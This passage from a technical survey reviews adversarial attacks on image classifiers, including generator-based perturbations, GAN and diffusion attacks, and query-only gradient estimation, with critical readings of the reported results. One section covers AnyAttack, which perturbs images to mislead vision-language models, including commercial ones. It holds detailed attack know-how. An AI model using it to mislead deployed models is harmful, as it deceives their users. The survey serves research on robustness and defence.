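Naseer and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to stronger gradients. Before any perturbation, all the differences a′_k − a_k are zero, so with 1,000 classes the fraction in brackets is 1/1,000. The gradient of the score of class y then has a weight of 0.999, compared with 0.01 under ordinary cross-entropy for an image recognised with 99% confidence. This is an advantage over ordinary cross-entropy, but GAP's outer logarithm gives nearly the same weight.

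With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as training images, the relativistic loss raised fooling rates on four other ImageNet networks by 7 to 9 percentage points compared with ordinary cross-entropy. A generator trained on comics fooled VGG-16 on 89% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 95% for one trained on ImageNet itself.

These attackers still had a surrogate trained on ImageNet. Naseer and colleagues removed that advantage too, by using a surrogate that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. With a budget of 10, a generator trained on comics against this surrogate fooled VGG-19 on 48% of photographs, ResNet-50 on 34% and DenseNet-121 on 32%. Random noise of the same budget fooled them on 24%, 18% and 17%. The rates of up to 88% in the paper's conclusion are for a budget of 32, at which noise alone fools VGG-19 on 61% of images.

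The paper also reports large gains over GAP, for example 99.75% against 80.8% on VGG-16. A later comparison suggests that the loss explains little of the difference. Nakka and Salzmann (2021) ran both methods themselves in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, and GAP fooled VGG-16 on 99.9% of images and CDA on 99.8%.

The original gap may be due to how each method enforces the budget. CDA clips each pixel value separately, whereas GAP scales down the whole pattern until its largest entry fits. If the budget is 10, one entry is 40 and the others are around 10, scaling reduces the others to about 2.5, while clipping keeps them around 10.

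As training went on, the generator's perturbations transferred better to ordinary networks and worse to adversarially trained ones, so a generator that transferred well to one group was not the best choice for the other. The patterns were smooth early in training and later developed strong local detail. Smoothing the generator's output before clipping raised the success rate on three adversarially trained networks from 65–75% to 76–85%, with a perturbation budget of 16.

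### Disrupting intermediate features

Nakka and Salzmann removed the labels and decision boundaries from the loss altogether. Their method, LTP, trains the generator to maximise

‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x̂)‖²,

where f_ℓ(x) is the output of one hidden layer for the clean image and f_ℓ(x̂) its output for the perturbed one. Khrulkov and Oseledets looked for the fixed pattern that changes a layer most under a linear approximation. LTP drops the approximation and lets the pattern depend on the image.

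The choice of layer matters because filters near the input detect colours and edges, which take larger perturbations to disrupt, while filters near the output respond to whole objects and are specific to one network. Nakka and Salzmann found that filters in the middle layers detect textures and look similar in different architectures, so a perturbation that disrupts them in the surrogate should also disrupt them in the target. They tried about five blocks of layers per surrogate and report that the best block did not depend on the target network.

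With ImageNet training images and a budget of 10, LTP fooled networks other than the surrogate on an average of 86.8% of images, compared with 76.5% for CDA and 73.5% for GAP. All three fooled the surrogates on close to 100% of images. The feature loss therefore improved transfer without making the attack noticeably stronger on the surrogate.

The next table averages over all pairs of surrogate and target drawn from five networks trained on ImageNet, including pairs in which a network is its own target.

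| Training images for the generator | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 79% | 81% | 89% |
| Comics | 77% | 81% | 91% |
| Paintings | 73% | 77% | 88% |
| Chest X-rays | 41% | 41% | 62% |

GAP lost only two points when comics replaced photographs, so a generator can transfer between these kinds of images without the relativistic loss. Using the pneumonia network as the surrogate is an even harder test of that loss. In this test, GAP averaged 59%, CDA 50% and LTP 68.5%.

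LTP's perturbations also worked against object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. With a budget of 16, they lowered the detectors' average accuracy score from 63 to about 10 out of 100. However, none of the generators raised the error rates of two strongly defended networks by more than about 7 points. Both networks already misclassified more than half of the clean images.

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) also moved away from single labels. Its generator learns to make the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images resemble its outputs for a sample of 1,300 target-class images, both in their overall distribution and in which images lie close to one another.

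### Features from self-supervised transformers

Perturbations learned from convolutional surrogates transfer less well to vision transformers. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two transformers trained on unlabelled images, DINO and MAE, as surrogates. DINO is trained to give matching representations to different views of the same image, so its features emphasise shapes. MAE is trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, and its features emphasise texture.

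A transformer layer computes several vectors for each image patch. It compares the "query" vector of one patch with the "key" vectors of the others to decide which patches should exchange information. Wu and colleagues' method, dSVA, trains its generator to minimise

λ · cos(S ⊙ K(x), S ⊙ K(x̂)) + (1 − λ) · cos(S′ ⊙ Q(x), S′ ⊙ Q(x̂)),

where K holds DINO's keys, Q holds MAE's queries, and λ is 0.5. The weights S and S′ multiply the features of each patch by the attention it receives in DINO and MAE, so the loss concentrates on the parts of the image that these models treat as important. (The published loss also multiplies the weights by 100, which makes no difference to a cosine.)

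Doubling every feature would greatly increase the distance used by LTP but leave the cosine used by dSVA at 1. To lower the cosine, the dSVA generator has to change the proportions between features.

Wu and colleagues tested twelve target networks with a budget of 10. dSVA fooled them on an average of 79% of images, compared with 55% for the best gradient attack tested. CDA reached 64% with its best convolutional surrogate but 76% with an ordinary supervised transformer, so changing the surrogate accounts for most of dSVA's advantage over the older version of CDA. With only one of its two transformers, dSVA reached 65% or 66%, less than CDA with the supervised transformer.

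The benefit of the new features is clearer on six networks trained to resist attacks, where dSVA averaged 73% and CDA with the supervised transformer averaged 61%, although dSVA still used two surrogates and CDA only one. Wu and colleagues did not compare dSVA with LTP, though it was the obvious earlier method based on features.

### Generators compared with gradient attacks

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under a shared setup. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an L-infinity budget of 16/255, with ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. The targets were four convolutional networks (including ResNet-50), four vision transformers and five defences. Two defences use robust training or smoothing, and the other three clean the image before classifying it.

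The success rate is the share of perturbed images that the target misclassifies, so it includes images that the target would have misclassified without an attack. The table averages the results by type of target and leaves ResNet-50 out of every column except the last.

| Attack | Type | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences | All 13 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | Generator | 99% | 79% | 53% | 75% |
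| CDA | Generator | 98% | 61% | 54% | 70% |
| dSVA | Generator | 90% | 53% | 42% | 59% |
| I-FGSM | Gradient | 29% | 12% | 25% | 28% |
| MI-FGSM | Gradient | 50% | 23% | 32% | 38% |
| MEF | Gradient | 94% | 82% | 60% | 78% |
| OPS | Gradient, transformed inputs | 99% | 95% | 82% | 91% |

I-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps, and MI-FGSM adds momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. Both are common baselines in generator papers, and LTP and CDA beat them easily. MEF, which searches for perturbations that stay effective when changed slightly, beats LTP by a small margin. OPS, which averages gradients over many randomly altered versions of the problem, beats every generator by a large margin. In 2019, Naseer and colleagues reported that their generator transferred to three ordinary networks on about 99% of images, while the best gradient attack from the same surrogate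 reached 59% to 75%. Gradient attacks have since overtaken generators, although the strongest ones need many gradient computations for each image.

The order of the generators contradicts the results of Wu and colleagues, in which dSVA beat CDA. On PiT, a vision transformer that appears in both papers, dSVA reached 36.5% in the benchmark and 50.5% in Wu and colleagues' tests, even though the benchmark allows a larger budget than their 10. Different versions of PiT or a problem in reproducing the generator could explain this. The generators also have different surrogates, because dSVA learns from DINO and MAE by design. CDA fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50, which would be unusual for a generator trained against ResNet-50. The ranking is therefore better evidence about the available generators than about their loss functions.

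Some of the success rates against defences also overstate the attack's effect. On the adversarially trained network, LTP reached 41% and I-FGSM, the weakest attack in the table, reached 40%, so most of these errors probably occur without any attack. But against a defence that uses a trained network to remove noise from the image, LTP reached 97% and I-FGSM 6%.

### Perturbations computed from the target image

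In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) attack models that process images and text together. Their generator computes a perturbation from an image that the attacker wants the model to recognize, rather than from the unrelated photograph to which the perturbation is added.

The generator starts from CLIP's representation of the target image. It learns to make CLIP's representation of the perturbed photograph similar to that of its target image and different from those of the other targets in the batch. This training needs no labels, so the researchers could use LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images from the web, before adapting the generator to particular tasks.

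An unseen version of CLIP ranked a caption of the target image first for 14.8% of the photographs perturbed by AnyAttack, compared with 6.8% for the best competing attack. On the task of judging whether a text follows from an image, AnyAttack had a success rate of 45%, compared with 25% for the best competitor. Without additional surrogate models, AnyAttack reached only 17.5% on this task, so the extra surrogates account for its lead there. Zhang and colleagues also report successful transfer to commercial systems from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

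*VisInject* (2026) reuses the public generator without retraining it. It notes that the attacker can choose a target image, but the generator has no built-in way to make a model output a particular phrase.

For a fixed target image, AnyAttack adds the same perturbation to every photograph. It is therefore closer to NAG than to GAP, but its generator takes a description of the target instead of random numbers. In the version described in the paper, this description is a vector of 512 numbers scaled to length 1, so the generator's outputs form a surface of at most 511 dimensions. Each point on that surface should be a universal perturbation towards a different target.

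### How much of the output depends on the image?

One could measure the fixed part of a generator's output by comparing the average perturbation with the individual ones:

fixed share = ‖average of g(x)‖² / average of ‖g(x)‖².

The share is 1 if every image gets the same perturbation and close to 0 if the perturbations cancel out on average. But it would miss a repeated texture that shifts from one image to the next. Equally wide light and dark stripes, for example, cancel out when averaged with a copy shifted by one stripe. A more useful test would add the perturbation computed for one image to a different image and record how much of the fooling rate remains.

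The published evidence is mostly indirect, but it suggests that perturbations for different images share a large component. Baluja and Fischer saw nearly identical perturbations across images. Poursaeed and colleagues write that the image-dependent mode "converges to simple patterns", though they also found features of the input image in the perturbations. Nakka and Salzmann traced the repeating patterns in their outputs to the texture filters that these patterns disrupt most. Convolutional generators tend to produce repeating patterns because they apply the same filters at every position.

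Fooling rates for untargeted attacks can't show whether a generator adapts its perturbation to the image. DM-UAP fooled VGG-16 on 98.4% of images with one fixed pattern and the same budget of 10, so a generator could reach nearly 100% on that network with perturbations that barely change between images. GAP's targeted results are better evidence that adapting to the image helps. On Inception-v3, its success rate rose from 52% with a universal perturbation to 89% with one computed for each image. Adapting to the image accounts for most of that rise if the universal perturbation came close to the best fixed pattern.

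Comics and paintings may work as training images because the generator largely ignores the image, or because it responds to edges and textures that they share with photographs. The much lower rates with chest X-rays fit the second explanation, but a generator trained on X-rays may instead have learned a worse fixed pattern. Applying the perturbation computed for one image to another would help distinguish the two explanations.

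Even a generator that adapts fully to each image returns the same single member of S(x) every time it runs. An attacker who wants several perturbations for one image has to train several generators or add a random input. ADA, one of the methods in the benchmark, adds random latent vectors and rewards variety in the parts of the image that the classifier attends to. Its average success rate was 44%, compared with 75% for LTP, but the benchmark doesn't show whether the added variety caused the gap.

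## Attacks built on GANs and diffusion models of natural images

GAP, CDA and LTP limit how much they change an image's pixels, but their training doesn't check whether the perturbed photograph still looks real. A GAN's discriminator can add this check. Other attacks search the outputs of a generative model of natural images for ones that a classifier gets wrong. Both approaches rely on a model of natural images rather than a model of the perturbations that fool a classifier.

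### AdvGAN and its discriminator

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, which trains a generator G and a discriminator D against a fixed classifier. The generator takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The classifier and the discriminator both receive the sum x + G(x), and the discriminator also receives unperturbed images. The generator minimises

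L = L_adv + αL_GAN + βL_hinge,

where α and β are weights.

- L_adv is the attack loss. In a targeted attack, it falls as the target class's score catches up with the highest other score.
- L_GAN = E log D(x) + E log(1 − D(x + G(x))), where E is an average over images and D gives the probability that an image is unperturbed. The discriminator tries to raise this quantity and the generator tries to lower it.
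- L_hinge = E max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c) penalises perturbations longer than c.

With an optimal discriminator, L_GAN is lowest when perturbed images have the same distribution as real ones. The simplest way to achieve this is G(x) = 0. The discriminator's best output is then 1/2 for every image, and L_GAN reaches its minimum of −2 log 2. On its own, the realism term therefore favours leaving images unchanged. Combined with the attack loss, it steers the generator towards perturbations that fool the classifier and leave few detectable traces.

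A generator can learn the distribution of perturbations from a discriminator only if the discriminator's real samples are perturbations known to fool the classifier. AdvGAN's real samples are photographs, which contain no information about the classifier. AdvGAN's generator also has no random input, so it produces only one perturbation per image. PDM, the diffusion model that imitates the output of an iterative attack, comes closer to learning a distribution of perturbations.

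The discriminator seemed to help the attack. On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, AdvGAN succeeded on 98.3% of images with the full loss and 91.1% without the discriminator. This is surprising, since a realism term restricts the generator. Xiao, Li and colleagues report only one success rate for each loss, so the gain may come from more stable training or a better choice of weights.

They also attacked Inception-v3 on 100 larger photographs and succeeded on all of them. Viewers who saw each original and its perturbed version for two seconds picked the perturbed one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. But the budget was 0.01 on a 0–1 scale, so no pixel value changed by more than 3 of 255 levels, which is hard to see whatever the training method.

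For black-box attacks, Xiao, Li and colleagues trained a surrogate to imitate the target's outputs. With a fixed surrogate, AdvGAN succeeded on only 10% to 13% of CIFAR-10 images. When they kept updating the surrogate with the target's outputs on the generator's latest images, the success rate rose to 79% for one network and 82% for the other. Evidently, a surrogate trained only on clean images can poorly predict how the target responds to perturbed ones.

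AdvGAN's results against defences are weaker than the paper's abstract implies. It beat FGSM and an optimisation attack in 14 of 15 combinations of network and adversarial training, but its success rates ranged from 6% to 29%. The 92.76% in the abstract is the accuracy that a defended MNIST network kept under AdvGAN's attack in a public contest.

Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, used one network as both the discriminator and the target classifier, and trained it to assign the wrong label to generated images. Their average success rate of 93% in targeted MNIST attacks therefore does not measure how vulnerable an independently trained classifier would be.

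### Adversarial images without an original

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the original image altogether. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) the label people give an image and f(x) the classifier's label. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

{ x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

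There is no original image to compare with, so there is no perturbation and no pixel budget. The definition covers ordinary adversarial examples that people still label correctly, and any unaltered photograph that the classifier misclassifies.

Song and colleagues search for such images with an AC-GAN, a GAN whose generator g(z, y) takes a latent vector z and a class y. An auxiliary classifier c, trained along with it, predicts the class of an image. The attack has three steps:

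1. Draw a random latent vector z⁰ with m entries and choose the class y that people should see.
2. Starting from z⁰, adjust z to minimise −log f(t | g(z, y)) + (λ₁/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ log c(y | g(z, y)), where f(t | ·) is the target classifier's probability for the wrong class t.
3. Ask five people to label the resulting image, and count a success if the majority choose y.

The middle term of the loss keeps z near its starting point. Without it, every search for a given class might end at the same image. The last term keeps the image recognisable as class y to the auxiliary classifier. But as *AT-GAN* (2019) notes, this doesn't guarantee that the image looks realistic to a person, which is why human labels are used.

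The first targets were two MNIST networks with certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change the label of certain images. For an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the proofs limit the success of any attack to 35.0% of images on one network and 5.8% on the other. Song and colleagues reached 86.6% and 88.8%, which is consistent with the proofs because the certificates apply only to the neighbourhoods of particular images. The test used only images that the network misclassified, so these rates are the share that people assigned to the intended digit. For the digit 1, the share was only 48% on one network and 57% on the other.

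Targeted attacks against adversarially trained networks succeeded on 85% of MNIST images, 84% of house-number images and 91% of faces classified by gender. PGD, which was limited to small perturbations but could produce any wrong label, succeeded on 10%, 60% and 21%.

The attack transferred modestly. An ordinary MNIST network correctly labelled 95.1% of the images created against its adversarially trained counterpart, compared with 99.5% of normal digits. Song and colleagues then let the search also add an optimised pattern of up to 0.3 per pixel, which lowered this accuracy to 78.3%. The pattern improved transfer to four of the five other networks, so much of the transfer came from an ordinary adversarial perturbation that the GAN does not constrain.

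### What "small" means for a latent vector

Latent changes of the same length can change the pixels by very different amounts. Let J be the Jacobian of the image generator at z. A small latent change ζ changes the image by about Jζ, whose length may be anywhere from the smallest to the largest singular value of J times the length of ζ. A small ball of latent changes therefore becomes approximately an ellipsoid in pixel space, with at most as many dimensions as the latent vector. For example, a latent step that slightly thickens a pen stroke may be as long as one that turns a 4 into a 9.

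A small L-infinity budget almost guarantees that an image's true label does not change. An attack that limits the change in the latent code instead needs another safeguard, such as human labels or an image model for each class, because a change within that limit may alter the true label.

### Diffusion models and autoencoders

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes diffusion models as the main image models now used for unrestricted attacks. Unlike the AC-GAN search, these attacks usually start from a real photograph. Many use Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on compressed images called latents. The encoder of its autoencoder turns an image into a latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into an image.

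According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), DiffAttack was the first method to create adversarial examples with a diffusion model. It runs the denoising process backwards to turn a photograph into a noisy latent, changes that latent to raise the classifier's loss, and then denoises it. One extra loss term alters how the model links image regions to words, and another preserves the image's layout.

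Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, write this kind of attack in a general form. The attacker adds δ to the latent at noise level τ and then applies

ẑ_(t−1) = a_t ẑ_t + b_t ε_θ(ẑ_t, t, C)

once for each step from τ down to 1. Here ε_θ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, C is a text description, and a_t and b_t are fixed numbers. The decoder turns the result into an image. To optimise δ, the attacker has to pass the classifier's gradient back through every denoising step, and the memory this takes grows roughly in proportion to τ. Earlier attacks therefore often used only about a tenth of the full process.

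IDATA avoids the memory problem by keeping two copies of the latent and updating each using the other, which makes every step exactly reversible. It can then recompute intermediate values instead of storing them, so memory use no longer depends on the number of steps. IDATA also restricts δ to the low-frequency part of the latent, which holds broad shapes rather than fine detail. Pan and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier diffusion attacks in success rate and visual quality.

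Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, removed the denoising and kept only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Their method, LTA, published in March 2026, encodes a photograph x as z₀ and takes 150 optimisation steps from there to minimise

−E[ℓ(f(T(Dec(z))), y)] + λ · mean of max(|Dec(z) − x| − ε, 0).

The first term is the surrogate's classification loss on the decoded image Dec(z), averaged over random resizing and cropping T. The second term penalises pixel changes beyond ε, with ε = 16/255 and λ = 10. Every ten steps, the method also slightly blurs the change in the latent to suppress visible artefacts.

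Shaar and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 surrogate, averaged over four other convolutional networks and four vision transformers. The DiffPure defence uses a diffusion model to clean images before classification. The typical pixel change is the root mean square change implied by the paper's image-quality scores, and the last column gives the share of images that viewers took for unmodified photographs.

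| Attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers | DiffPure | Typical pixel change, of 255 | Taken for unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTA | 91% | 86% | 64% | 19.7 | 19% |
| DiffAttack | 50% | 42% | 36% | 17.4 | 57% |
| P2FA | 94% | 68% | 22% | 11.5 | 12% |
| BFA | 92% | 73% | 27% | 11.5 | – |
| GI-FGSM | 63% | 30% | 16% | 13.0 | 19% |

GI-FGSM optimises pixels using the surrogate's loss, while P2FA (2025) and BFA disrupt the surrogate's hidden features. LTA fools far more networks of every kind than GI-FGSM. It beats P2FA and BFA on transformers and cleaned images, but not on convolutional networks.

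The comparison isn't at equal perturbation size, though. If no pixel value changes by more than 16 levels, the root mean square change can't exceed 16, so LTA's average of nearly 20 means its perturbations often exceed the limit. The penalty is too weak to prevent this. Even if every pixel value exceeded the limit by 10 levels, the penalty would add only 0.39 to the loss, whereas fooling the surrogate can lower the loss by several units. Changing ε from 4/255 to 32/255 left the success rate at about 90%.

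The autoencoder accounts for much of the change. Encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack typically changes it by about 13 levels, because the latent can't hold all the fine detail. LTA performed best with a VGG-16 surrogate, with an average success rate of 98%, but this surrogate also produced its largest changes, about 29 levels. Shaar and colleagues attribute the success to VGG-16's simpler features, though the larger perturbations explain it equally well.

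They attribute LTA's transfer to the low frequencies of its perturbations, which different architectures may share and cleaning may fail to remove. They measured a larger share of low frequencies in LTA's perturbations than in those of the other attacks. But when they blurred the latent change more strongly, the success rate fell from 98% to 82%, so fine detail also contributes.

Using an image model also doesn't guarantee natural-looking results. The eight viewers in the study judged 91.5% of untouched photographs to be unmodified, but only 19% of LTA's images, the same share as for GI-FGSM. DiffAttack's images looked far more natural but transferred far less. LTA takes 38 seconds per image and DiffAttack takes 68, compared with half a second for GI-FGSM.

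### The data manifold and the perturbation set

The data manifold contains natural-looking images, while the perturbation set S(x) contains changes to one image x that fool one particular classifier. Replacing the classifier therefore changes S(x) but not the data manifold or any model of it.

The AC-GAN and Stable Diffusion's autoencoder don't describe the perturbation set, because they were trained without any information about which images fool the target. The attacker has to run a new optimisation for each image, as DeepFool does, and each successful search returns one fooling image. The search also can't reach most of S(x). Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses a 256-by-256 image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, so its outputs form a surface of at most 4,096 dimensions.

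If the image really looks natural, a successful search shows that the classifier makes mistakes on or near the data manifold, including in places that defences against small pixel changes don't protect. It doesn't show how many of these mistakes there are or how they relate to ordinary adversarial perturbations.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) measured how far ordinary adversarial examples lie from the data manifold. Stutz et al. built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts with known rotations, shifts and other transformations, so they knew the manifold exactly. When they searched for the image on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example, they almost always found the original image, which meant the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same for handwritten characters, where they approximated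 the manifold around each image by the space spanned by its 50 nearest neighbours.

Random noise would also make a nearly right angle with the manifold. In a space of 784 pixels, the component of a random vector inside a given 50-dimensional subspace has only about √(50/784), or a quarter, of the vector's length, while the perpendicular component has about 97%. The experiment shows that ordinary perturbations do not lie along the manifold, but not that they are closer to perpendicular than random noise would be.

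Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. They trained a separate image model for each class, so that the perturbed image would keep its true label, and perturbed the model's latent vector instead of the pixels. They found such examples, but with much more difficulty than ordinary ones. The changes were also more meaningful, such as an 8 losing its tail. When they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the success of these attacks fell along with the test error, while the success of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, that is, natural images that the network has not learned to classify.

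Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, argue that leaving the manifold also harms transfer, because networks agree less about images far from it and an attack that drifts away exploits peculiarities of its surrogate. Their method keeps a strict pixel budget but passes each perturbed image through a "manifold anchoring" step before computing the surrogate's gradient. They report better transfer for ten existing attacks. However, the anchoring step is often just resizing the image or reducing the number of colour levels, and attackers already used random resizing to improve transfer, so the gains are weak evidence for the manifold explanation.

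### High-variance and low-variance directions

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, compared PGD on pixels with PGD on the latent vector of an image model. They also trained networks on the perturbed images from each attack. The table gives the accuracy of these networks under both attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10, pixel attack | CIFAR-10, latent attack | ImageNet, pixel attack | ImageNet, latent attack |
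|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| On pixel attacks | 50.2% | 8.5% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| On latent attacks | 3.2% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| On both | 49.8% | 28.5% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Training on one attack gave little or no protection against the other, so the two attacks must find largely different perturbations. The table doesn't show which attack is stronger, because latent and pixel budgets are not comparable.

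The two attacks also moved images in different directions. Xiao, Yang and colleagues computed the principal components of the training images, not of collected perturbations. Latent attacks mostly moved images along the components with the highest variance, while pixel attacks mainly increased the variance along components that normally have very little.

The paper's analysis of Gaussian data suggests why. Suppose the loss is the negative log-likelihood under a Gaussian distribution whose variance along component i is λᵢ. A step of pixel length s from the centre along that component raises the loss by

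s²/(2λᵢ),

which is 100 times larger for a variance of 0.01 than for a variance of 1. An attacker with a pixel budget should therefore choose a low-variance direction. A linear image model without noise stretches each latent direction by √λᵢ, so a latent step of length s moves the image by s√λᵢ and raises the loss by s²/2 for every component. The preference for low variance disappears, and equal latent steps cause the largest pixel changes along high-variance components. In this simple model, the attacks differ in direction because they measure size differently, not because they exploit different flaws in the classifier.

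Xiao, Yang and colleagues also compared directions under the same L2 budget, which removes this difference. On CIFAR-10, attacks reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 12% when confined to the 500 highest-variance components, 22% when confined to the 500 lowest, and 5% when allowed to use all 3,072. Both groups of directions contain many perturbations that fool the network, so ordinary adversarial examples can't be limited to low-variance directions.

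Mouton's doctoral thesis, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), gives a finer breakdown. Mouton used a modified DeepFool to find short perturbations for 10,000 images on each of twelve networks, then measured how much each principal component of the training images contributed to the perturbations. The datasets were CIFAR-10 (with and without augmentation), CINIC-10 and house numbers.

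| Components of the images | Share of image variance | Contribution to the perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 70% | About 1% or less in total |
| Middle | 29% | Highest per component |
| Lowest | 1% | Generally 40% to 80% in total, little per component |

The lowest components contribute so much in total mainly because there are so many of them. Mouton's measure also sums absolute values rather than squares, which gives many small contributions more weight. For example, if a perturbation has one entry of 1 and a hundred entries of 0.1, the small entries make up 91% of the sum of absolute values but only half of the squared length.

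These results are compatible with the damage done by the 500 highest-variance components on CIFAR-10. Image variance is so concentrated that those 500 probably include all of Mouton's top group and much of the middle group, where each component contributes most. When Mouton restricted the search to a few top components, the label changed only after obvious changes to the image, such as blacked-out regions or shifted colours.

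## Learned spaces as search spaces for query-only attacks

An attacker who can only submit images to a classifier and read its answers must estimate the gradient from queries. Searching a low-dimensional space of likely perturbations reduces the number of queries. This space can be spanned by principal components or consist of a trained network's outputs. The rest of the attack stays the same, so these experiments directly compare linear and nonlinear models of perturbations.

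*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, divides query-based attacks into score-based ones, which use the classifier's confidence in each class, and boundary-based ones, which use only the predicted label. Even with scores, estimating a gradient directly, by measuring how the score responds to each pixel value, takes two queries per value. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gives the total as 536,406 queries for one gradient of a 299-by-299 image.

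### Estimating a gradient from labels

HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) is a boundary-based attack that several later methods extend. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a cat as a fish. HSJA starts from a photograph of a fish, blends it with the cat until the result lies on the edge of the fish region, and then repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the direction that leads most directly into the fish region.
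2. Move the image in that direction.
3. Blend the result with the cat photograph again, using a binary search to find the image nearest to the cat that the classifier still labels as a fish.

The image keeps its wrong label throughout, so additional queries serve to bring it closer to the cat.

For the first step, let φ(x) be +1 if the classifier labels x as a fish and −1 otherwise. The attacker draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and computes

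g = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b,

where δ is a small step. Directions that lead into the fish region count with a plus sign and the others with a minus sign, so after the flips nearly all of them lean the same way. Their average estimates the normal to the decision boundary.

The accuracy of g depends on the dimension n of the space from which the directions come. A random unit vector has an average component of about 0.8/√n, ignoring sign, along any fixed direction in that space. After the sign flips, B vectors add up to about 0.8B/√n along the true gradient, while their sum has a total length of about √B because they are nearly perpendicular. If the space contains only a fraction ρ of the gradient's length, the useful component shrinks by that factor. The expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

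0.8 ρ √(B/n).

In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) prove this for very small steps and exactly perpendicular directions, which requires B to be at most n. For larger steps, they prove a lower bound that falls as the boundary becomes more curved.

With 100 queries in the full space of 150,528 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.02. Restricting the search to a random subspace doesn't help, because such a subspace contains about √(n/d) of the gradient's length, where d is the full dimension, and n cancels out of the formula. This matches the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues. A space saves queries only if its share of the gradient's squared length is larger than its share of the dimensions. Because the cosine grows with the square root of the number of queries, the space reduces the queries needed by a factor of ρ²d/n.

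Li, Xu and colleagues report that a space with a sixteenth of the dimensions can contain half of the gradient's length. For such a space, the formula predicts a fourfold reduction in queries and a cosine of 0.04 for 100 queries, but the paper gives 0.06.

A smaller space can be worse, because the estimate's cosine can never exceed ρ. Suppose a 100-dimensional space contains a tenth of the gradient's length. With 100 queries it gives a cosine of 0.08, twice that of the larger space, but more queries can raise it only to 0.1. The best dimension therefore depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

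### Principal components against smooth patterns

QEBA is HSJA with the random directions restricted to a subspace. Li, Xu and colleagues compared three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions:

- The spatial subspace contains patterns of 56 by 56 pixels enlarged to 224 by 224 by interpolation.
- The frequency subspace contains the lowest frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses.
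- The PCA subspace contains the top principal components of gradients from surrogate models.

According to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), earlier work had estimated gradients along principal components. For QEBA, Li, Xu and colleagues averaged the gradients of five ImageNet networks on 280,000 images. They write that the images came from the ImageNet validation set, but that set has only 50,000.

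The target was a ResNet-18, and the test used 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of pairs for which the attack brought the mean squared error below each of two thresholds, which correspond to typical pixel changes of 8 and 2.6 levels out of 255.

| Queries | Threshold | HSJA | Spatial | Frequency | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
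| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 0.0001 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three subspaces cut the number of queries by roughly half. The differences between them are small for a test with 50 pairs, where each pair counts for two percentage points. The PCA subspace did no better than the other two, which need no surrogate and assume only that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that 280,000 images are too few to find the best components in 150,528 dimensions.

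The sampling may also limit PCA's performance. QEBA draws directions uniformly from the subspace without using the singular values, so the 9,408th component gets as much weight as the first.

### Replacing PCA with a decoder

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, replaced the linear subspace with a trained network f. Their attack, NonLinear-BA, draws a random latent vector v and uses f(v) as the direction u in the estimate. For f, they tried the decoder of an autoencoder, the decoder of a variational autoencoder, and the generator of a GAN, all trained on gradient images rather than photographs. For ImageNet, the three networks and the PCA baseline learned from the same 500,000 gradients, which came from the five surrogate architectures that QEBA used.

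The paper's theory gives little reason to expect a curved surface to beat a linear subspace. The general bound on the cosine gets worse as f becomes more curved. Another theorem states that for any linear projection there is a nonlinear one with a better bound, but the proof uses

f′(x₀ + u) = f(x₀) + Ju − ½α‖u‖Ju,

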